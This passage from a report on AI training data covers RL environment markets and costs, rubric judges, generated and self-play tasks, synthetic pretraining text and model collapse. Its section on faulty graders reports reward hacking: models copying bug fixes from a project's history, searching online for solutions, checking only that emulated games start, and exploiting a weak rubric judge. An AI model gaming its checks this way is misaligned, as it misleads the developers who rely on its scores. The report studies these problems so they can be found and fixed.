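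In July 2026, Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune and said its annual recurring revenue had reached $2 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Most environment makers are far smaller. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees. One of them, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

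More money does not automatically bring more good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may, for instance, have a language model write the tasks they are paid to write themselves. One researcher complained that many replicas are buggy websites, quickly generated with AI and useless for training.

### How much compute a task uses

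A cheap task can be a false economy if the developer then spends a lot of compute on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost from the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens of output from the model Grok 4. They expected attempts at a typical task to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

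If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argued that spending only $100 to make such a task would make little sense. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models.

Erdil and his two colleagues work for Mechanize, which sells tasks and would benefit if developers accepted their argument. Their result also depends heavily on their assumptions. They say that the 64 attempts follow DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 64 for DeepSeekMath and only 16 for R1. With 16 attempts, the cost falls to $120 per run, or $600 over five runs.

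The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. He noted that public prices can easily be three times what companies pay for the compute, and that many training tasks take far fewer than 500,000 tokens. On this view, spending on environments would be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because developers can buy more compute much more easily than they can produce more good tasks.

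Evidence from 2026 suggests that Mechanize's prediction was too high for ordinary training tasks. Most prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were below $2,000. In Mechanize's June 2026 discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, the company's own staff say that developers buy cheaper tasks in bulk for training and pay more per task for evaluations, which they run repeatedly on unreleased versions of a model. Erdil adds that a training run usually uses each task only a couple of times, because the model needs variety.

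### When the grader is wrong

Reward hacking often starts with a defect in the data. The grader is part of the task, and if it accepts something other than what the developer wanted, training rewards the wrong behavior. Models have passed software tasks by searching for the solution online, or by looking in the project's history for a version where a programmer had already fixed the bug.

A single mistake of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard task. Fifteen try to solve it and fail, while one passes by copying the fix from the project's history. GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, so training makes the model more likely to copy the next time. The defect's influence therefore grows as training goes on, unlike that of a bad web page in pretraining.

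A grader can also reject good work. If it rejects every attempt, the developer has wasted the compute. If it accepts only attempts that happen to meet a requirement missing from the prompt, the model learns to guess what the tests check.

Developers therefore test the grader before they train on it. For a software task, the tests should fail on the unrepaired program and pass once a known repair is applied. Developers can also delete the project's later history, restrict internet access, and read successful attempts for signs of cheating. Each time they find a shortcut, they change the task and check it again. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

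Tests become less reliable as tasks grow. Mechanize gave models 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console. The same game and button presses should always produce the same images, so a program can check for exact matches with a reference emulator. The models tested whether games started on their emulators but never played them. The emulators typically started games well but ran them poorly during play. A grader that checked only the first few seconds would have missed most of the faults.

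Mechanize's staff say that early software tasks could often use the tests that came with public projects, because the prompts listed exactly what to do. Newer models handle such instructions well, so training them requires tasks that leave some requirements for the model to work out. Those tasks are harder to grade.

### Rubrics and model judges

For work that a program cannot check, such as medical advice, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A language model judges which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

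R = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for naming the safe dose, 3 for listing side effects, 2 for advising when to see a doctor, and 4 for not recommending the drug to people with kidney disease. An answer that omits the side effects but meets the other criteria scores 11/14, or 0.79.

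In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model can exploit such a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel models rejected.

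| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical and science | Wrongly accepted, medical | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% and 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% and 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score levelled off. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

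A better judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. Judges who used the rubric rated the model higher after training with the strong judge, but those who assessed the whole response without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This is probably because every criterion in these datasets rewarded the presence of something, so adding material could earn points, while false statements and digressions often went unpenalized.

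*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same divergence between training reward and an independent measure of quality. It notes that a developer with a large dataset can rarely write specific, checkable criteria for every prompt, so some criteria are generic. Experts are therefore valuable for writing rubrics too. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026, although some companies were trying to get models to write them.

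Another approach rewards the form of the reasoning and needs neither answers nor a judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, group similar steps of a reasoning trace and draw a map that links groups whenever one follows another. The reward is

R = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how closely neighbouring groups are connected and L is the average number of links between two groups. Training on old AIME problems raised Qwen3-4B's average on four maths tests from 64.5 to 72.2 percent. Training with the correct answers gave 71.7 percent. Scores on WildBench, a test of open-ended requests, rose by about 30 percent.

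The maths result is weaker evidence for this reward than it looks. Two other methods that don't use correct answers, one rewarding the majority answer and the other rewarding low uncertainty, reached 71.1 and 71.5 percent. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the model more consistent, whichever reward is used. Separately, a well-organised trace can still reach a false conclusion.

### Programs that generate problems

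Where a program can check answers, it can often write the problems too. A procedural generator picks random numbers, puts them into a template and calculates the answer. It can produce unlimited problems, but a model can master the template and stop learning from them. Greater variety requires more generators, and people had to write most of these by hand.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, had a language model write them from programming-contest problems. Such a problem comes with correct programs, which can calculate the answer for any valid input. The pipeline works as follows:

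1. The language model identifies what makes the problem larger, such as the length of a list, and whether each input has exactly one correct output. Problems with several correct outputs drop out.
2. The model writes a generator that produces random inputs of a chosen size.
3. Several correct programs solve the generated problems. If they disagree, the generator or the problem is faulty.
4. A second check makes sure that the answers vary enough, so that a model cannot succeed by repeating the same one.
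5. The pipeline defines a range of difficulty levels that fit the model's token limit and the program's time limit.

The team got 2,739 working environments from 4,973 problems. The model in training reads a problem with particular numbers and works out the output by reasoning, without writing a program.

During training, 64 environments are active at a time, and each adjusts its difficulty d to the model's success rate a:

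new d = d + β(a − τ)

Here τ is the target success rate and β sets the speed of adjustment. If the model does better than the target, the next problems are larger. When an environment's difficulty stops rising, another environment replaces it.

Training in the new environments raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on five tests from 35.9 to 54.3 percent. Training on 7,500 ordinary MATH problems raised it to 52.0 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new environments. Their main benefit was that the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training on fixed collections levelled off earlier. Results also kept improving as the number of environments increased from 8 to 2,739.

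A poor task can still pass the automatic checks. In one contest problem that Xu and colleagues give as an example, the solver may reverse the signs of numbers at the start and end of a list to make the total as large as possible. The generator they show produces only positive numbers, so reversing signs never helps and the task becomes simple addition. Both checks still pass because the correct programs agree and the answers vary.

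### Self-play

In self-play, the model being trained also invents the tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used tasks about short Python programs. The model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs.

To create a task of the first kind, the model writes a program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program, discards the task if there is an error, and records the output as the correct answer. The same model then tries to predict that output several times without running the program. The interpreter checks its predictions, and training rewards the model in both roles. As the solver, it gets 1 for a correct answer. As the author, it gets

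reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise

where s is the solver's success rate. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that the model barely manages. One that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves four times earns 0.5.

The average maths score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose by 10.9 points, and that of a version specialised in code rose by 15.2, although all the training tasks were about programs. On maths and code combined, the method beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems by an average of 1.8 points. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

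Zhao and colleagues call this training with "zero data", but that applies only to the reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen models that had already learned to program from human-written code. Qwen models had improved with random rewards in other experiments, so part of the gain may have come from strengthening existing habits. The method also needs a check as dependable as a Python interpreter, which most office work lacks. Xu and colleagues further object that a model cannot set tasks harder than it can devise.

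### Environments that models build

Software agents need more than a puzzle with an answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, automated the construction of full software tasks and released 45,320 of them as OpenSWE. They started with 572,114 pull requests for Python projects. Candidates needed a described problem and a change to the program itself, not only to its tests. Several agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, then built each task:

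1. One agent searches the project for instructions on how to install and test it.
2. A second agent writes a recipe for a container with the right version of Python and the other software the project needs.
3. A third agent writes a script that runs the relevant tests, adding new ones if necessary.
4. The system runs this script before and after the original programmer's repair. The tests must fail the first time and pass the second.
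5. A fourth agent reads the results and looks for cheating, such as a script that always reports success. If something is wrong, it sends the task back with an explanation.

The work took 64 machines about two weeks and cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. But many of the tasks were too easy, or impossible because the test did not match the description. To find the useful ones, the team had another model, GLM-4.7, attempt every task four times. The team kept the successful attempts at tasks that GLM-4.7 had solved once or twice. This filtering left about 9,000 environments and raised the total cost to $1.47 million, or about $160 for each one kept.

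Fu and colleagues used about 13,000 successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. They removed any attempt that used a command for downloading newer code, because that code might contain the fix. Qwen2.5-32B then solved 62.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2 percent after the same training on SWE-rebench. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.0 and 63.4 percent. The larger model's score on 500 MATH problems also rose, from 60.4 to 72.6 percent. These gains reflect GLM-4.7's ability as well as the quality of the environments, because the models were trained to imitate it.

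Models can also write new tasks instead of recovering old ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, started from 100 working tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. They measured how often the model in training solved each task, then chose a change that should bring the success rate close to 50 percent. A task solved 80 percent of the time gets harder, and one solved 20 percent of the time gets easier. The method assumes that a substantial increase in difficulty lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points.

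A language model then rewrites the instructions, files, solution, tests and container together, because changing only one would make the task inconsistent. The task is accepted only if its solution passes its tests. This check catches tasks that do not run, but the same model writes the solution and the tests, so both can contain the same misunderstanding.

The team produced about 200 drafts to get 100 working tasks. After RL on those tasks, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters solved 49.2 percent of one set of command-line tasks, up from 40.0 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 73.4 to 77.1 percent. Training on 100 tasks that a model wrote using simpler methods raised the command-line score to as much as 46.8 percent, so adjusting the difficulty accounted for only part of the gain.

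Writing the tasks took fewer than 3 million tokens, or under 30,000 per finished task. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, this cost less than 45 cents per task. That figure excludes the cost of running the containers and measuring difficulty. The method also needed 100 good tasks to start from.

| Project | Starting material | Working tasks | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | about 90,000 pull requests | 2,294 | 2.5% |
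| SWE-rebench | 450,000 pull requests | 21,336 | 4.7% |
| OpenSWE | 572,114 pull requests | 45,320 | 7.9% |
| SCALER | 4,973 contest problems | 2,739 | 55% |
| Envs-FORGE | about 200 drafts from 100 existing tasks | 100 | about 50% |

These yields do not account for how difficult the tasks are or for undetected faults. The two highest come from projects that started with well-organised material, including correct programs for the contest problems and working tests for the existing tasks. Automation has made it much easier to multiply tasks in software and mathematics than to create the first good tasks in a new field.

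### Records of real use

Companies with many users have another source, the records of people using their products. A record of someone working with a coding assistant contains a real request and the steps that followed, and it may show whether the person kept the result. Kourabi and Patel say that user data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, post-train competitive models without the resources of a leading laboratory. Users also run into problems that neither a task writer nor a model would think of. Erdil gives the example of someone accidentally pasting a huge document into a password box.

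To make a task from such a record, the developer still has to reconstruct the files and software as they were at the time and turn the user's satisfaction into something a grader can measure. Private software projects are easier to convert because they come with a history and tests. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups specifically for their code.

Access to this material is uneven. Google owns widely used programs for documents, spreadsheets and email, and can see how people use them. According to Kourabi and Patel, it has also made it harder for others to copy data from products such as Gmail. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Other owners cooperate with AI companies. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has a partnership with Anthropic, and Barber and Denain think such partners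 often help build environments or tasks.

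## 2025 to 2026: reasoning traces and synthetic text enter pretraining

Developers can also use a strong model's solutions to maths, coding and office tasks to train other models. DeepSeek trained its smaller distilled models on such text in January 2025, when this was a late step in training. By the end of 2026, some developers were also including these traces in mid-training and pretraining, along with trillions of tokens of other model-written text.

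### Reasoning traces in mid-training

The K2 Team's two most recent generations of models show the change. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens. Most of this data was natural text, but some was questions and answers that a small model had written about web pages. The team added reasoning traces only in mid-training, which had four stages.

| Test | After pretraining | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
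|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0.0% | 17.6% | 25.1% | 53.2% | 46.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 26.3% | 31.3% | 27.8% | 43.9% | 55.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 74.3% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 75.2% |

The traces greatly improved reasoning and hardly changed the model's score on general knowledge. The maths score fell in the last stage, when the team trained on very long documents. These were mostly books and code because the team could find few good reasoning traces of that length. For comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.7 and 0.2 percent on AIME 2025. As far as the team knows, their developers had not used reasoning traces in mid-training.

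The maths traces came from a collection of about 250 million problems. Two open models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the solutions. DeepSeek had used only 26,000 maths questions for R1, but the two collections are hard to compare. According to *K2-Horizon*, which reuses the larger collection, programs generated more than 80 percent of the problems in it, many of them from templates. Questions about prime numbers and factors made up 4 percent of the problems but 59 percent of the attempts in which Qwen3 ran out of tokens. Such a collection gives a model a lot of practice in writing out steps, but much less variety than its size suggests.

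### Adding thoughts to ordinary documents

Many documents other than maths problems also leave out the reasoning behind what they state. *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which the next token is 890, the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. To find it, one divides n³ + 100 by n + 10 and gets a remainder of −900, which means that n + 10 can be at most 900.

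Researchers at Microsoft had a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write an expert's thoughts about the difficult parts of each document. They added these thoughts to the end of the document and trained on the whole text by ordinary next-token prediction. The method needs no questions, answers or graders. It also gives more weight to difficult material, because the model writes about 50 percent more for documents that involve advanced reasoning than for those that involve none.

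They then pretrained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the added thoughts and one without. The thoughts took up so much of the token budget that the model without them saw about three times as many documents.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 100 billion | 19.2% | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Text with added thoughts | 100 billion | 50.1% | 21.8% | 46.7% |
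| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 47.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |

With added thoughts, a model needed about a third as many training tokens to reach the same average score. It did better at maths than Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 150 times as much text, but scored 11 points lower on MMLU, which also tests factual knowledge. Added reasoning can help a model use what a document contains, but it does little to supply facts from documents the model has never seen.

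Wang and colleagues also simulated a shortage of text by limiting both models to 10 billion tokens of original documents and training each on 40 billion tokens in total. The ordinary model therefore trained on its documents four times, and its progress slowed or stopped. The other model trained on each document once, along with the thoughts added to it, and kept improving. Adding thoughts may therefore help more than repeating documents once fresh text runs out, although this test used less than a thousandth of the text in a current corpus.

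The threefold saving doesn't include the compute needed to write the thoughts. Part of the gain also comes from distillation, since the model that wrote them had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. But the gain isn't only copying, because the trained model can outperform the one that wrote the thoughts. After mid-training on text with added thoughts and then fine-tuning, a version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 57.5 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 53.2 percent for the model that wrote the thoughts. The researchers suggest that explaining a text is easier than producing it, so a weaker model can write explanations that help a stronger one.

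### Rewriting and reinforcement learning during pretraining

Another way to get more out of existing text is to have a model rewrite it. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rephrase web pages in styles such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. They reported that this made pretraining on noisy web text about three times as fast.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, combined rewriting with reinforcement learning. The method splits each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. The model in training writes several continuations of the beginning, and a stronger model writes an improved version of the original continuation. A judging model compares the original, the improved version and the model's own continuations, and training makes the best one more probable and the worst one less probable.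 The judge usually chooses the original or improved text early in training, but later starts to choose the model's own continuations.

The researchers tested the parts of this method by continuing to pretrain a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text chosen for its unsafe content. In the table, quality is how often a judge prefers the model's writing, and the starting model scores 50.

| Training text | Quality | General tests | Safety tests |
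|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 47.6 | 76.9 |
| Original text | 54.5 | 47.9 | 75.5 |
| Rewritten text | 52.7 | 48.4 | 86.5 |
| The model's own writing, without a judge | 2.0 | 29.5 | 99.5 |
| Original text and 16 attempts, with a judge | 73.6 | 49.1 | 91.1 |

Rewriting alone made the model safer but had little effect on its general ability. The large improvement in quality came from having a judge choose among the model's attempts. Without a judge, training on its own writing ruined the model, which still had a near-perfect safety score, probably only because garbled text is harmless. In another experiment, replacing a small fine-tuned judge with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the quality score from 72.1 to 84.3.

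For mid-training, Tan and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B insert thoughts between passages of web and maths text, where they could help predict what came next. Llama-3-8B first learned to imitate this text. Then, in a round of reinforcement learning, it wrote its own thoughts and a continuation, and earned a reward if a judge found the continuation close enough to the original human text. After a final round of ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, the model averaged 38 percent on five reasoning tests, compared with 12 percent without the mid-training.

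These methods need much more compute than next-token prediction because the model has to generate text during training. The Meta team acknowledges this but argues that the extra compute may be worthwhile once a developer has run out of text. Neither experiment shows that the gains hold in a model hundreds of times larger.

### What K2-Horizon trained on

The K2 Team did use synthetic text on that scale, though without reinforcement learning in pretraining. *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, is among the most complete public accounts of a current model's data. The team pretrained four of its six models on about 22 trillion tokens each and the largest on 15.1 trillion. The table shows the mixture from which the team derived the final mixtures.

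| Category | Share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% | Web pages, papers, patents and forums, but also rewritten pages |
| Texts showing chosen behaviours | 16.4% | Model-written plans, arguments, lesson plans and analyses |
| Source code | 13.4% | Mostly public code |
| Maths reasoning | 12.7% | Model-written solutions, study guides and dialogues |
| Code reasoning | 11.6% | Model-written programming tasks and solutions |
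| Other languages | 5.0% | Mostly web text |
| Instructions | 4.1% | Conversations, mostly with model-written answers |

The team's own pipelines produced a pool of about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, though the number used to train each model may differ. The four mainly model-written categories make up 44.8 percent of this mixture, or about 9.9 trillion of 22 trillion tokens, so the four models were probably trained on roughly as many synthetic tokens as the pool contains. For the largest model, the same share is about 6.8 trillion. The true figures are higher because the web category also includes public collections in which about three-quarters of the tokens are rephrased, translated or otherwise synthetic. The final mixture moved about four percentage points from web text to maths and other languages.

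Worked solutions with explicit reasoning make up nearly 17 percent of the corpus's 22 trillion tokens. That is about 3.7 trillion tokens, more than 800 times as much text as in DeepSeek's larger fine-tuning set for R1.

The team chose the mixture above over one with less web text and more maths and instruction data. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the rejected mixture averaged 40.5 percent on 13 tests, against 36.6 for the web-heavy one. But when the team fitted scaling laws to small models and extrapolated to 31 billion parameters, the web-heavy mixture had the higher predicted score, 57.4 percent against 55.1. The team suggests that small models benefit quickly from dense, exercise-like text but soon exhaust it, while larger ones have the capacity to learn from the web's variety. The forecast extends to models 20 times as large as any in the fit and trained on 340 times as much text,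 and the team did not report training a large model on the rejected mixture to check it.

Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens. After this stage, but before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the largest model solved 92.5 percent of the 2026 AIME problems. DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8 percent on the 2024 exam only after full post-training. Although the two exams may differ in difficulty, much of the learning that once happened in post-training now happens earlier.

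One source for this stage was 21 million pull requests from GitHub, which record programmers' changes but rarely their reasoning. The team had a model write a task description and the reasoning before each change, then inserted this text between the original, unaltered files and edits. This produced 14.6 million documents with 181 billion tokens. Agents running on Qwen3.5 also attempted tasks based on pull requests, which produced another 2.3 million records with 70 billion tokens.

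Fine-tuning the largest model used 330 billion tokens, mostly from attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The team kept both failed and successful attempts for the first 280 billion tokens, then repeated only the correct ones for the last 50 billion.

The team also got better records than the teacher could produce alone. The teacher succeeded on 54 percent of 168,990 tasks, most of them in programming. The team reran the failures with an adviser, a second model that could see the correct solution and the hidden tests. The adviser was not allowed to reveal either, but it could insert a doubt into the teacher's reasoning when the teacher was about to submit faulty work. This raised the share of tasks with a successful record to 73 percent.

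Reinforcement learning was small by comparison, taking 4.7 days for the largest model against 8.6 for fine-tuning. The team trained five specialists, in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. Three of them used 5,600, 7,500 and 15,000 tasks. The tool-use specialist trained for 100 steps of 2,048 attempts each. Attempts averaged 11,000 to 18,000 tokens, for a total of about 3 billion, including the tools' output. But most of K2-Horizon's teachers had gone through extensive reinforcement learning at other companies, so these figures understate how much the model's abilities depend on reinforcement learning.

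### On-policy distillation

A developer with several specialist models still has to combine them into one. Training a single model on every subject at once is difficult because improving its performance in one subject can worsen it in another.

Ordinary distillation never shows the student model how to continue from its own mistakes, because the teacher's texts do not contain them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token. Training reduces the difference between the two, usually measured at each position as

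D = Σ p_S(v) · ln( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, and p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. Suppose the next token must be 12 or 14. If the student gives them 80 and 20 percent, and the teacher 20 and 80 percent, D is 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4, or 0.83. If they agree, D is zero. An attempt of 8,000 tokens thus brings 8,000 corrections, whereas reinforcement learning with an outcome reward brings one mark.

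In 2025, the Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting from a Qwen3-8B model that scored 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation also increased the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0 to 93.3 percent, but reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation cannot replace the methods that made the teacher good.

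DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, uses both methods in turn. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as maths, programming and agent work, using fine-tuning and then GRPO. A single model then generated its own attempts and learned from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. Distillation replaced the mixed-subject reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for the previous version.

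The K2 Team used the technique only for its smallest model. For the largest, it combined the parameters of the five specialists directly, which takes a few minutes and needs no training text. *K2-Horizon* reports that the merged model kept most of the gains. On a banking test with simulated customers, the score was 11.0 percent before reinforcement learning, 24.0 for the specialist and 19.5 for the merged model. On a test of following instructions, the merged model outscored the specialist, 65.2 percent to 60.7.

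### Traces from competitors' models

Training on a model's reasoning traces is an inexpensive way to transfer its abilities to another model, so companies try to stop competitors from collecting them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models, and they generally show users only summaries of the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its model Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, far less than a pretraining corpus but about seven times the size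 of R1's larger fine-tuning set.

Hiding the reasoning only partly protects it. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The K2 Team did much the same with programmers' finished code. The reconstructed reasoning need not match the original to be useful, as long as it leads from the question to the answer.

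A developer can also get traces without breaking anyone's rules. The K2 Team used open models, which show their full reasoning, as teachers. It removed answers written by certain Llama and Qwen models from public collections, probably because those models' licences put conditions on such use. It is still hard to know where a trace originally came from. *K2-Horizon* mentions that many of its teachers call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, and the team filters out those examples. The teachers' developers may have trained them on output from Claude or ChatGPT, but the teachers could also have picked up the names from the many conversations with both on the web.

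### Model collapse

Training on model-written text once seemed likely to fail for a more basic reason, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated this. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

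Rare words disappear first. Suppose one word in a thousand in the original text is the name of a particular plant, and each generation of models learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample omits the name is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 percent. A model that learns only from that sample will never write the name, and neither will its successors. Other names become too common by chance, and those errors also carry over to later generations.

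Shumailov and colleagues discarded the human text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation, the decline was much smaller. In April 2024, a few months before the *Nature* paper, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had shown why keeping old data helps. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If developers add each new dataset to all the earlier ones, the error grows only as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds 1.65. Gerstgrasser's team found the same pattern in experiments with small language models.

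Selecting which synthetic examples to keep can also prevent collapse. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect check can work, because it brings in information that the generating model lacks. In the Meta experiment, for example, the model's own writing improved it when a judge was used but ruined it otherwise. Reinforcement learning against known answers works in the same way, since the answers come from outside the model.

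Model collapse has therefore not stopped developers from using synthetic text, but a milder form of the problem is easy to find. When the K2 Team had GPT-OSS write programming tasks, 73 percent of the tasks ended by wishing the reader good luck. In the team's records of coding agents, the project was always in a folder called "workspace". The trained model kept looking for that folder when the files were somewhere else, and its success rate fell by 40 percent. The team had to notice each pattern before it could remove the good wishes and vary the folder names.

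To measure repetition more generally, *K2-Horizon* uses compression. A program that shortens files by finding repeated patterns can shorten repetitive text more than varied text. By this measure, the team's first model-written texts were much more repetitive than natural text, but the final ones were nearly as varied as natural text. Microsoft, by contrast, tried to keep model-written text out of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining altogether, so leading developers still disagree about whether using it is worth the risk.

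### Why wrong answers can still teach

STaR and DeepSeek-R1 kept only solutions with correct answers, but the K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic pretraining text for correctness. It reasons that a model learns from each token in a document separately. If a solution of several thousand tokens contains the line 2 + 2 = 5, one token is wrong, but those around it still show correct notation and useful methods. Discarding the whole solution would lose these and make the collection less varied. The team does remove defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless repetition and text that breaks off.

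Chandra and colleagues found that synthetic solutions with wrong answers can be better training data than human-written solutions, and looked at why. They read twenty solutions from a 27-billion-parameter model, ten with wrong answers and ten with correct ones. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor errors, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. So the final answer is a poor guide to how much correct reasoning a solution contains. The synthetic solutions were also more predictable to the small model they trained, with a starting loss of about 0.57 compared with 0.86 for the human ones, which suggests that their style was already familiar.

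They then tested how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate. They had a model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false theorems, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training solutions for Gemma-2-2B | Score on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23% |
| Model-written, ordinary wrong answers | 19% |
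| 25% thoroughly wrong, the rest with correct answers | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly wrong | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly wrong | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly wrong | 8% |

Wrong answers therefore help only when most of their steps are sound. Correct answers still worked better in this test, and training only on bad reasoning left the model below the 12 percent it had scored before fine-tuning. This supports the K2 Team's decision as long as its teachers rarely produce nonsense, which is a safer assumption for familiar maths than for problems at the edge of a strong teacher's ability. The experiment covered only the fine-tuning of small models, so it does not show how errors add up over trillions of tokens of pretraining.

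### The human material behind synthetic text

Almost every pipeline in *K2-Horizon* starts from something that people made.

| Synthetic text | Starting material | Amount produced |
|---|---|---|
| Texts showing chosen behaviours | Questions from Quora and web searches, and an index of 994 million web documents | 3.18 trillion tokens |
| Programming tasks | 1,304 implementations of standard algorithms and 57 million Python files | 259 million tasks |
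| Reasoning behind code changes | 21 million pull requests | 181 billion tokens |
| Maths solutions | About 250 million problems, most of them generated by programs | 1.2 trillion tokens |

The texts in the first row show how much text models can generate from relatively few documents. A model turned the original questions into about 6 million deeper ones. For each of these, a search program found eight relevant documents, and GPT-OSS used them to write many kinds of text, such as a legal memorandum, a plan with a fixed budget or an argument from first principles. The texts average about 530,000 tokens per question and draw on at most 48 million of the 994 million documents. Many of them can use the same page, so they repeat and rearrange its facts without adding new ones.

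Where the rules are known, programs can replace people as a source, as in most of the maths collection. The team also used a program to add questions to good web pages, such as which words appear exactly three times, and count to find the answers. Elsewhere, starting from real material mainly keeps the output varied and feasible. When a model was given only a site's name and asked to invent tasks for a web-browsing agent, it wrote fluent requests that often depended on buttons and pages the site did not have. The team got usable tasks by showing the model the actual page first.

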